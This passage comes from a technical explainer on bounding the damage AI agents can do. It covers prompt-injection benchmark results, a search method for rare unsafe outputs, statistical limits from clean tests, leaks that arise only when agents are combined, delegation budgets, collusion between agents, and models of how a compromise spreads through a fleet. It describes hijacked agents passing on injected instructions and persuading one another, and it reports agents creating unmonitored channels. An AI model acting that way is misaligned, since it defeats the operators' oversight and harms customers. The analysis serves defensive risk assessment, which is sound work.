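A separate check shows the limits of blocking combinations. Without running a model, Muruaga took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, another public benchmark, and worked out whether the rules would allow each attacker's call, given what the agent had already done.

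| Rules | Data theft permitted (544 cases) | Direct harm permitted (510 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Complete set | 0% | 60.4% |
| One rule missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |

The 60.4% of direct-harm cases that remained, about 308 attacks, needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. A fraudulent refund from the shop's agent would also need only one, so a rule against combining lookup with email would not reduce the $120,000 in refunds. The shop would need its refund cap to limit them. The bottom row shows why the list of prohibited pairs needs to be complete, since removing a single pair let through about 217 thefts.

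The rules also block some legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the rules blocked every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated that approval. With simulated approval, the drop ranged from almost zero on travel tasks to 13 points on Slack tasks.

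Muruaga's test inserts one fixed attack at one point in the session, so it doesn't represent an attacker who mixes harmful calls with legitimate ones over many steps or learns from refusals. Muruaga describes the results as observed rates, not worst-case bounds.

The shop's definition of blast radius assumes that the attacker chooses every call, so a short script could replace the model in this test. The script would call the lookup tool with a filter that matches everyone, attach the results to an email, and issue refunds as fast as the refund system allowed for 20 minutes. If the settings work as recorded, the copy should show 40,000 leaked records and 600 refunds. If it showed 900 refunds, the shop's static estimate was too low. The script tests only the sequence its author thought of, so another sequence could still do more damage.

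### Searching for unlikely behaviour

To find out what the model itself might do, a tester can search through its possible outputs instead of sampling a few. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a search program called BOA that does this. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary tests mostly produce likely outputs, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests may comply only in unlikely ones.

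BOA treats the possible outputs as a tree. From each point, it extends the text by four tokens in up to ten ways. A second model rates how safe each branch looks. BOA explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that seem most likely to turn unsafe. When a branch contains a complete tool call, BOA executes the call in the test environment and continues from the result.

The search needs a cut-off, because the tree grows too fast to explore completely. A fixed probability would not work. A reply of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, even though nothing in it is unusual. BOA therefore compares each run with typical runs of the same length. It keeps a run of *n* tokens if

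probability of the run ≥ *ε* × expected probability of the first *n* tokens of a run

The tester chooses *ε*, which Lin and colleagues call the likelihood budget. A smaller *ε* admits less likely runs and makes the search longer. The result is a safety score:

*S* = total probability of the safe runs within the budget / total probability of all runs within the budget

If BOA exhausts the budget without finding an unsafe run, no unsafe run is likely enough to meet the cut-off. Runs below the cut-off remain unexamined, and together they may have a large probability because there can be so many of them. Suppose the runs within the budget include safe runs with a combined probability of 45% and unsafe runs with a combined probability of 5%. The safety score is 0.90, but the agent's real chance of behaving unsafely could be from 5% to 55%, because the other 50% is unexamined. With the same coverage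 and a perfect score of 1.0, it could still be as high as 50%. A tester should therefore report how much of the total probability the search covered.

The search can also run out of time before it exhausts the likelihood budget. Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, allowing 600 seconds per prompt. BOA samples a few continuations of any branch it doesn't finish and averages their scores, which gives an estimate without any guarantee. Lin and colleagues report that BOA found unsafe runs that the usual single run or handful of samples had missed.

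BOA needs the model's token probabilities, which companies that rent a model often cannot get in full. It also tests the agent only against the attack it is given, so a perfect score on one malicious email doesn't show that the agent would resist another. BOA labels runs only as safe or unsafe, so a tester would also have to compare states to learn how much damage each unsafe run caused.

### What a clean result leaves open

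Suppose the shop attacks the copy 300 times with the real model in place. The worst run leaks 12 records, and no run exports the whole database. The worst damage seen is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, so the maximum is at least 12 records and, if the static assumptions hold, at most 40,000.

The lower bound would probably rise with more testing. If the runs are independent and the attacks stay similar, the worst of 600 runs is as likely to fall in the second 300 as in the first. Another 300 runs would therefore have up to an even chance of including one that does more damage than any of the first 300.

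The absence of bulk exports also limits how common they can be. If each attack had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually ask how large *p* could be before this chance drops below 5%. The answer, known as the 95% upper limit, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

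| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the rate | Expected exports in 10,000 similar attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If 300 test attacks produce no bulk exports, the true rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 100 bulk exports in 10,000 similar attacks. It may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

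Repeating the same attack gives less information than running the same number of different attacks. *No Task Fails Every Time* measured how similar the outcomes of repeated runs of a task are, on a scale from 0 (no more similar than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). Across 100 combinations of model and task, the correlation was 0.212. Suppose the shop's 300 runs were 30 attacks repeated ten times each, with the same correlation. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.212, or about 2.9. The 300 runs would then count as about 103 independent runs, and the upper limit would rise from 1.0% to about 2.9%.

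The same caution applies to the best published result on prompt injection, in which Claude Opus 5 with full safeguards resisted ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. The upper limit would be about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, and about 2.3% if the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those tested, but real attackers look for whatever works. A new model version, prompt or tool makes the earlier runs weaker evidence.

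*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast rare failures before any occur. It estimates how likely each query is to produce a given harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, and by extending this trend they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These probabilities give more information than a count of failures, which would be zero both for a query that fails once in a thousand tries and for one that fails once in a billion if neither failed in the test. But the forecast assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can deliberately choose queries that differ.

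Even a very low rate of bulk exports would be too high for the shop, because a single one would expose every customer. If one attack in 10,000 caused a bulk export, 10,000 attacks would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 independent runs without a bulk export. Blocking broad filters would take much less work.

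## Adding up authority across a team of agents

Suppose the shop splits its support agent in two. The lookup agent keeps the lookup and refund tools and writes its findings to a shared folder, which a new email agent reads to answer customers. Assuming that refunds can't carry text, the lookup agent can no longer send data outside the shop, and the email agent has no access to the customer database. An assessor who examined each agent separately would therefore estimate the loss from leaked records at zero for both. Together they can leak all 40,000 records, a loss of $400,000, because the lookup agent can copy the whole database into the folder and the email agent can attach the copy to a message.

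Adding up individual figures can also give too high a total. Suppose the shop instead ran two complete copies of the original agent. The two figures would add up to $800,000, but both copies would be able to leak the same 40,000 records, so the loss could not exceed $400,000. Taking the larger of the two figures gives the correct answer here, but for the split team the larger figure is zero.

Refunds follow a different rule again, because paying out twice costs twice as much. How to combine the figures therefore depends on the effect:

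| Effect | How to combine the figures | Each agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking the same records | Count each record once | 40,000 and 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Refunds with separate limits | Add | 600 and 600 | 1,200 |
| Refunds with one shared limit | Use the shared limit | 600 and 600 | 600 |
| A leak that needs both agents | Analyse the agents together | 0 and 0 | 40,000 |

*FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much data an agent can see during a task. The agent and all its sub-agents share one ledger, and a fact counts against the limit only the first time any of them successfully requests it.

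### The reachable set of the whole team

A team's blast radius depends on everything its members can reach together, including by passing data or instructions to one another. The closure calculation for a single agent also works for a team, provided that the graph includes shared storage and messages as links. For the split team, it runs as follows:

| Round | What becomes possible | What it requires |
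|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup agent reads all 40,000 records | Lookup tool |
| 2 | It copies them into the folder | The records and permission to write there |
| 3 | The email agent reads the copies | Permission to read the folder |
| 4 | It sends them outside the shop | The records and the email tool |

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking agents one at a time cannot rule out such a leak. The proof needs only two harmless capabilities and a rule that anyone with both gains a forbidden one. Two agents with one harmless capability each are safe separately, but together they are not. This can happen only because the rule has two requirements. If every rule had only one, any route to the forbidden capability would start from a single agent's capability, so that agent could already reach it alone.

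Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. To measure how common they are, Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often a team could do harm.

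*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) calls a capability emergent if a system can reach it only through rules with several requirements. An assessor can find the harms that exist only because agents work together by comparing each agent's closure (everything it can reach under the rules) with the closure of the whole team.

Spera also proposes a test based on minimal unsafe sets, combinations of capabilities that lead to a harm but stop doing so if any one is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain such a set. An assessor can quickly check whether a given set is minimal and unsafe by computing its closure, then computing it again with each capability removed in turn. According to the paper, this check is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely, but this appears to be a mistake. Listing every minimal unsafe set, however, can take too long.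 If a harm needs ten ingredients and each can come from either of two tools, there are 1,024 such sets. The shop doesn't need the list, because one closure over its own team's capabilities shows whether the team is unsafe.

Pooling capabilities also treats every agent as able to pass everything to every other agent, so the test would flag the lookup and email agents even if nothing connected them. Treating each link as a requirement, as in the table of rounds, avoids this false alarm. Splitting the agent without removing the link leaves the team's maximum loss at $520,000. If the shop removed the folder and the agents had no other link, the closure would stop after the first round, and the maximum would fall to the $120,000 in refunds. But the email agent could then not tell customers anything about their orders, so the shop would more likely restrict what the folder accepts.

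The assessor must also state which agents the attacker controls. An attacker who controls only the lookup agent could leak the whole database if the email agent follows instructions in the folder about which files to send. If the attacker controls only the email agent, they get just the records that the lookup agent puts in the folder during normal work, unless the email agent can also send instructions to the lookup agent.

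All this assumes that someone can list every agent and link. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three arrangements: teams that one organisation governs, teams that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. It warns that once agents interact across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. If an outside supplier ran the email agent, the shop could not inspect that agent's tools or other connections. The safest estimate would then count anything written to the folder as leaked, which would raise the lookup agent's own figure from zero to 40,000 records.

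### Authority along a chain of delegation

When an agent creates sub-agents, software can limit what it passes on. In Muruaga's model, the set of permitted resources that still fit within an agent's remaining budget never grows along a chain of delegation. The proof of this monotonicity theorem compares a sub-agent with its parent:

1. The sub-agent may use only resources that both its parent's permissions and its own role allow. It therefore has no permission that its parent lacks.
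2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and can only add to it.
4. With a ceiling that is no higher and a used amount that is no lower, the sub-agent cannot have more budget left than its parent.
5. Any resource in the sub-agent's blast radius is therefore one that the parent may use and that fits within the parent's remaining budget, so it is in the parent's blast radius too.

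The same argument applies to each further delegation, so no agent in the chain can reach a resource that the first agent could not.

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.4. If the ceiling stays the same, every later agent has at most 0.6 left. With Muruaga's default, which cuts the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each delegation, the second agent has 0.3 left and the third has 0.09. The fourth has nothing, because its ceiling of 0.343 is below the 0.4 used.

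The theorem holds only if software outside the model enforces steps 1 to 3 and gives each resource the same score for every agent. Muruaga therefore assumes that an attacker can take over one agent or tool server, but not the enforcement software.

Muruaga argues that the theorem still holds if an attacker controls two or more agents. This is true of the theorem as stated, because each agent's blast radius lies within the first agent's, so their combined blast radii do too. But the theorem concerns which resources each agent could use next, so it doesn't limit how much several agents could do in total.

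Step 3 can also fail after delegation, even with only one sub-agent. Suppose the parent in the example keeps working and uses another 0.5, which leaves it 0.1. If the sub-agent received a copy of the earlier total, it still has 0.6. It could then open a shared team document, which scores 0.40 in Muruaga's examples and exceeds the parent's remaining budget. To prevent this, whatever the parent uses after delegating must also count against the sub-agent's budget.

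### Parallel sub-agents and copied budgets

Copying the running total to each sub-agent matters more when an agent starts several at once. If the ceiling is 1.0 and 0.4 is already used, three sub-agents could each use another 0.6. The total would reach 2.2, even though none of them started with more budget than their parent had left. Lowering the ceiling to 0.7 leaves each sub-agent 0.3, which still allows a total of 1.3. With the original ceiling and one shared counter, the three can use only 0.6 between them.

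Muruaga's paper doesn't specify which of these happens. It defines the used amount along a single line of agents that starts with the user, and requires software to update that amount atomically, meaning in one indivisible step, before each action. This would protect a counter shared by siblings, but the paper never specifies that they share one. Its 99 delegation tests cover chains of two to eight steps, and the list of what they test doesn't mention sibling budgets.

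The paper does address concurrent sub-agents when it discusses prohibited combinations of actions. Software must check their actions one at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent could ask to read customer records while another asked to send an email, and the software could approve both because it would check each request without accounting for the other.

The shop could run into the same problem with its proposed refund cap of $5,000 a day. Suppose the agent has paid out $2,000 and then starts three sub-agents, each with the remaining $3,000 as its own limit. They could pay out another $9,000, for a total of $11,000 that day. If the refund system enforces the cap itself, it counts all the agents' refunds together, so the total can't exceed $5,000.

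*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why narrower permissions don't stop agents from overspending a shared budget. Two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission and both spend the last dollar, because holding a permission doesn't use it up. Reconciling separate copies of the budget counter afterwards doesn't prevent this either. If two disconnected agents each see one unit left, both can spend it, and the merged counter may then read zero, which looks correct even though they have spent two units.

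One remedy is to divide the budget in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a whole tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget if every agent follows the rule

own spending + budgets given to sub-agents ≤ own budget

An agent without sub-agents stays within its budget by assumption. Any other agent's total is its own spending plus its sub-agents' totals. Those totals are no more than the budgets it gave them, so its total fits within its own budget. Repeating this argument up the tree shows that the first agent and everything below it together stay within the first agent's budget.

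This rule prevents overspending but can leave budget unused. If the three siblings received 0.2 each, none could open the team document that scores 0.40, even though their combined 0.6 would cover it. Zhu and Wang therefore let agents transfer unused budget, removing it from one agent before another can spend it. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026), a draft internet standard, also specifies that delegation transfers authority instead of copying it. A shared counter allows the most flexible use of the budget, but every agent must be able to reach it before acting. Zhu and Wang show that if agents lose contact with one another, they cannot all remain free to spend a shared unit of budget without risking overspending, so someone has to assign it to one of them beforehand.

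Even with transferred budgets, agents can overspend if a reply goes missing. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two workers are each allowed one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinating software assumes the payment failed and lets another worker use A's allowance. Worker B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments with authority for two. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because a delayed reply looks the same as a failed payment. Zhu and Wang's method keeps the amount charged until the payment system confirms the outcome, and releases it only on proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. They tested the method with model checking on small cases and with simulated crashes in a two-process database, but not in a live deployment.

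Permissions are easier to bound than budgets. *L3M* (2026) presents software for agents that create other agents. It proves that a descendant's permissions stay within those of the first agent, except for any added through its ancestors' own references and mail. Its budget proof covers only one batch of loans from a parent to its sub-agents at a time.

### Agents that pass individually and fail together

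A limit on each agent's authority can miss problems that arise from the roles agents play for one another. Parisel measures authority by span, which is how far apart two resources are in the company's structure. An agent's direct radius is the largest span between any two actions it is authorized to take. Its effective radius also includes the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

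One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that agents that exchange messages can influence each other, because even an agent that only receives tasks can return a result containing injected instructions. A link counts only if the span between the two agents' actions reaches a threshold. This span is measured between one agent's write actions and the other's read actions if they share a resource, and between all of their actions if they exchange messages.

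Parisel then looks for three conditions, any of which counts as collusion, even if no agent intends harm:

- An agent can approve another agent's access and can also influence that agent.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- An agent can influence another, and their combined reach includes two areas that company policy keeps separate.

Parisel's example has ten agents in six sets, with an influence threshold of 0.219 and an individual limit of 0.5. It leaves out the third condition to isolate the other two.

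| Set of agents | Direct radius | Effective radius | All within limit? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with wide authority | 0.875 | 0.875 | No | No |
| Linked pair with no approval role | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Yes | No |
| Linked pair, one with wide authority | 0.875 and 0.219 | 0.875 and 0.219 | No | No |
| Approver that influences the agent it approves | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Yes | Yes |
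| Requester that influences its approver | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated agent with one action | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

In the fifth set, the approver decides whether to release something to the requester after reading evidence that the requester wrote. A hijacked requester could therefore invent evidence for its own request, even though neither agent comes close to the individual limit.

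Both colluding pairs have the same radii as the linked pair with no approval role, so any limit low enough to reject the colluding pairs would also reject that pair. Telling them apart requires a list of which approvals unlock which resources, and someone at the company has to write it. If an approval is missing from the list, the first two conditions will miss any collusion that depends on it.

Parisel leaves open whether a bound for a group can be calculated from individual radii. Direct radii alone cannot give a useful bound. If the company divided the two actions of the agent in the first set between two agents, each agent would have a direct radius of zero, but the actions would still be 0.875 apart.

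The influence threshold can also hide the shop's leak. If the folder, the refund system and the mailbox all belonged to one team at the same depth as the teams in Parisel's example, no span between them could exceed 0.016, far below the threshold of 0.219. The graph would then contain no link between the lookup agent and the email agent. In the fifth set of Parisel's own example, the approver also writes to a queue that the requester reads, but the graph omits this link because the span is only 0.014.

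For a worst-case estimate, the shop should set the threshold to zero so that every link counts. If its policy also kept customer data separate from outgoing email, the third condition would flag the two agents. Counting every link would produce more false alarms, because the graph treats an agent that can write one file as having all the authority of any agent that reads it. The graph would show only that the pair needs review, so the shop would still have to compute the closure to find that the pair could leak 40,000 records.

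## Modelling how a compromise spreads from agent to agent

Suppose the shop runs 50 copies of its original support agent, and all of them read and write one file of notes about customers. A closure for this team would link every copy to every other through the file, so an attacker who hijacked one copy might hijack all 50. Contagion models estimate how many agents a compromise typically reaches, based on how often a copy reads the attacker's text and how often it obeys.

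### Infection and common causes

A compromise can spread through messages, shared files and shared memory. A hijacked copy could email the shop's support address, where another copy would read the message as if a customer had sent it. It could also leave instructions in the notes file for the next copy that opens it. Shared memory, such as a conversation history that several agents use, carries text in the same way, and software often loads it into an agent's context automatically. An agent doesn't need to delegate authority to another to spread the compromise, because each newly infected agent acts with its own permissions.

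In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because they depend on the same model, credential or supplier. If the company behind the shop's model released a faulty update, all 50 copies might start to misbehave even though none had influenced another. Removing the notes file would slow an infection but would not protect the copies from a faulty update.

As with insurance policies, adding more agents does not average out a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, prove this for expected shortfall. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

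*M* × *p* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*

Here *p* is the probability of the shared failure, *M* is the extra loss per agent when it happens, and *μ* is the average loss from unrelated failures. The level *τ* is 95% if the measure covers the worst 5% of outcomes, and *p* must then be no larger than 5%. In the earlier insurance example, a shared failure had a 1% chance of raising the average loss from $1,000 to $100,000, so expected shortfall would stay near $20,800 per agent in any large fleet. Without the shared failure, it would fall to $1,000.

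After an incident, it can be hard to tell whether agents infected one another or failed from a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee note that fleet-wide totals can't separate the two, since both make agents fail together. If 30 of the shop's copies went wrong within an hour, the shop would need a record of what each copy had read to find out whether the problem had spread between them.

### The branching model

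The simplest model of infection has one parameter, *R*, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. The first agent infects *R* others on average, those infect *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below one, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

If *R* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the spread slows only when few uninfected agents remain or when someone intervenes. Suppose each step takes five minutes and a person shuts down the whole fleet after 20. The compromise then has time for four steps:

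| *R* | Expected total with no time limit | Expected total after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 31 |

When *R* is close to one, a small change in it can make a large difference to the expected number of compromised agents. Raising *R* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples that number if nobody intervenes, but adds only about one agent if the fleet stops after four steps.

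These totals are averages over very different outcomes. If the number of agents that each compromised agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, 45% of compromises at an *R* of 0.8 never spread beyond the first agent. This distribution is a common assumption when there are many small, independent chances of infection. A few compromises spread widely, so the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the mean.

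In the worst case, the compromise reaches every agent connected to the first one, directly or through others, whatever the value of *R*. Suppose each of the shop's 50 copies has its own refund limit and every compromised copy runs for the full 20 minutes. With five compromised copies, the expected number at an *R* of 0.8, refunds would cost $600,000. The leak would cost $400,000 however many copies took part, for a total of $1 million. With all 50 copies compromised, refunds would cost $6 million and the total would be $6.4 million. Under its own definition, the shop should report $6.4 million and give the $1 million separately as a typical outcome.

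The branching model also assumes that each infection succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when all the agents run the same model. Suppose an attacker's text has a 10% chance of working on the shop's model, and when it works, each compromised copy infects five others. The average *R* is 0.5, so the formula gives an average of two compromised copies. But because the copies share a model, nine attacks in ten would stop at the first copy and the tenth would reach nearly all 50, for an average of almost six. An attacker who could test the text on the same model beforehand would send only a version that worked.

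### Cross-infection between two kinds of agent

A single *R* can hide spread between different kinds of agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, studies hidden instructions that lie inactive in many agents until something triggers them. The paper's model of spread has two classes: networked agents, which can write messages and shared data, and more isolated agents, which still use some of what the networked ones produce. Each number below is the average number of new compromises that one compromised agent causes before someone removes it:

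| Source of the infection | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An assessor who looked only within each class would find rates of 0.75 and 0.45 and conclude that any outbreak dies out. Following one compromised networked agent through both classes gives a different answer:

1. Spread among networked agents alone produces 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 of them, including the first.
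2. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents.
3. Spread among isolated agents raises the 1.6 to 1.6 / (1 − 0.45), or about 2.9.
4. Those 2.9 infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents.

Each networked agent therefore leads to 1.6 new ones by way of the isolated class, and the outbreak sustains itself. Matsuoka's general test covers these steps. If *a* and *d* are the rates within the two classes, both below one, and *b* and *c* are the rates between them, cross-infection sustains the spread when

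*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. The matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the number of new compromises eventually grows or shrinks at each step, gives the same result. It is 1.092, so new compromises grow by about 9% a step.

Matsuoka then supposes that the operator isolates messages, quarantines imported data, stops agents from changing their stored instructions, and removes compromised agents sooner. The rates within the classes fall to 0.35 and 0.12, and the rates between them to 0.08 and 0.10. The spectral radius drops to 0.381, and a compromise that starts with one networked agent reaches about 1.7 agents in all. Cutting the rate of infection from isolated to networked agents from 0.55 to below 0.34 would alone have stopped the growth.

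Matsuoka made up both sets of numbers to illustrate the method, so they don't show how well the controls would work. The matrix also leaves out common causes of failure, such as a faulty release that reaches every agent simultaneously. These count as outside events, so a fleet with a spectral radius of 0.381 could still all fail at once.

### Splitting a fleet into blocks

Nagaraj and Lee model a large fleet as a random network. Each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability *q*. Their branching ratio, *β* = *c* × *q*, plays the part of *R*. They show that if *β* is below one, a compromise that starts at one agent reaches a negligible share of the fleet. If *β* is above one, it may still die out early, but otherwise it reaches a share *S* that satisfies

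*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*)

An agent escapes only if no link passes the compromise to it. When a share *S* of the fleet is compromised, an average of *βS* links pass the compromise to a given agent, and the agent escapes with probability e^(−*βS*). The probability that an initial compromise becomes a large outbreak is also *S*, so the average share of the fleet compromised, across all initial compromises, is *S*².

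Nagaraj and Lee then divide the fleet into *m* isolated blocks of equal size. A compromise that starts in one block cannot leave it, so a large outbreak reaches *S*/*m* of the fleet. Solving the equation for several values of *β* gives:

| *β* | Large outbreak, undivided fleet | Average over all compromises, undivided fleet | Large outbreak, five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% | 6% |
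| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 16% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 19% |

The theorem assumes that agents keep the same average number of links after the split. An operator who deleted the links between five blocks without replacing them would also cut *β* to a fifth, for example from 2 to 0.4, which would prevent large outbreaks.

*S*/*m* is the typical size of a large outbreak in a very large fleet, although Nagaraj and Lee call it a cap. At worst, a compromise that starts in one block spreads to the whole block. If the shop divided its 50 copies into five blocks of ten, at most ten copies would be compromised, with $1.2 million in refunds. The leak would still cost $400,000 if every block used the same customer database.

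The limit also depends on where the compromise starts. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an attacker who starts in every block can do as much damage as in an undivided fleet. For the shop, the attacker would have to send five emails, one for each block, to an address that block handles. Blocks would therefore contain an accidental fault much better than a deliberate attack.

Blocks must cut every route between agents, including ordinary conversation. Nagaraj and Lee add a second network for persuasion, in which a compromised agent simply asks another to do something and makes the request look authorised. If each agent can address *c*′ others on average and each accepts with probability *p*, the combined ratio is

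*β* = *cq* + *c*′*p*

If technical links contribute 0.8 to a fleet's ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4, the ratio is 1.2, so a large outbreak is possible even though an outbreak spreading by either route alone would die out. If persuasion alone has a ratio of 1.5 and the operator divides only the technical network, a large outbreak still reaches at least 58% of the fleet, however many blocks there are. The shop would leave the persuasion route open if it gave each block its own notes file but let copies email the other blocks' support addresses.

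Adding the two ratios assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the compromise by both routes. If it could pass on only the persuasive request, the larger ratio would determine whether a large outbreak could occur, and the fleet with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 would be safe from one. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

Running different models in different agents may reduce *q*, since an exploit written for one piece of software often fails on another. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that this would help less against persuasion, because a convincing request is tailored to a task rather than to a particular model. They offer no measurements to support this.

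### Spread in a smart home and in workflows

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured spread directly by planting faults in teams of agents and recording which tasks then used the faulty data. In one controlled test, a planner wrote a device schedule with a wrong entry. A household assistant read the schedule once, and its shared memory carried the error into every later conversation. By the time an alert came, 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 15 of the 81 tasks had used the faulty data and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 would have followed without intervention.

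Zhan and colleagues also tested seven workflows, each with seven agents at three sites. When the alert came late, a median of five tasks had already used the faulty data, 48% of the tasks it would eventually have reached. Cancelling commands already waiting to run would have had almost no effect, because by then agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented.

The controlled tests used scripted workers instead of language models, so a task counted as affected whenever it used faulty data. In a separate experiment with real models, a team of agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar and controlled actual lamps. Zhan and colleagues ran it 161 times with six combinations of models, including some runs without a fault. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. When that model was the planner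 at the top of the team, at least six other agents then worked from the wrong plan.

This adoption rate of 100% is far above the success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues found for prompt injection, but the two rates measure different things. An agent may recognise that an injected instruction is telling it to do something wrong, whereas a false booking looks like any other booking. An operator who used injection rates to estimate how far false data would spread would greatly underestimate it.

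Stopping the agent that caused the fault often comes too late. Zhan and colleagues compared several responses in 54 runs of the workflows. They counted a run as contained if no action the operator had marked as needing protection used the faulty data after the alert.

| Response to the alert | Runs contained, out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
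| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything later in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 54 | 100% |

Zhan and colleagues propose Airlock, a system that records which task read which output and follows those records forward after an alert. Full quarantine pauses every task that used the faulty data. The selective cut looks for the least disruptive set of permissions to block, such as the assistant's permission to switch lamps, and lets the assistant keep answering questions. Some of those answers may still be wrong, because the operator chose to protect only the lamps.

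Airlock's records have to keep up with the agents. When Zhan and colleagues spread a workflow of 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and Airlock contained only one of 22 runs. In the other 21, it correctly reported that it could not confirm containment. The design also assumes that faults don't evade it and that all data passes through monitored channels. Agents can create channels nobody planned, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they turned a shared package repository into a message board.

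These results mean that, to achieve a containment time of 20 minutes, the shop must stop every copy that has read the attacker's text. If a person stopped only the copy that raised the alarm, the others could keep issuing refunds and writing notes.

### Notification delay between vendors

When agents belong to different companies, someone has to warn the others when something goes wrong. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), by three engineers at the network equipment maker Ericsson, simulates this for mobile phone networks. The simulation has 15 agents from three vendors, using 30 tools. When a tool starts giving bad results, agents from other vendors keep calling it until they learn of the problem. The shared tool is a common cause of failures across the agents, and the damage grows the longer the warning takes.

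| How other vendors learn of the problem | Mean delay | Mean radius | 95th percentile of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service visibly deteriorates | 3.0 hours | 7.71 | 18 |
| Each vendor monitors its own tools | 33 minutes | 3.82 | 9 |
| Standard notifications to all vendors | 55 milliseconds | 3.01 | 5 |

The median radius was 3 whether each vendor monitored its own tools or vendors used standard notifications, so faster notice mainly prevented the larger incidents. A simpler arrangement, in which each pair of vendors set up its own alerts with a delay of under a second, had a mean radius of 3.24. Most of the benefit therefore came from notifying the other vendors at all, with little added by the proposed standard.

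The radius is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues label it as affected services but calculate it as the number of tool calls during the delay, harmful or not. Their stated rate of two calls a minute would produce about 360 calls in three hours and practically none in 55 milliseconds, but they report 7.71 and 3.01. They also drew the delays from assumed distributions instead of measuring them in a network. The simulation supports the claim that shorter delays reduce exposure, but its figures are not a sound basis for predicting by how much.

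### Where transmission rates come from

Matsuoka breaks the rate at which one class of agent infects another into five factors:

rate = contacts per hour × hours active × P(delivery) × P(success) × P(persistence)

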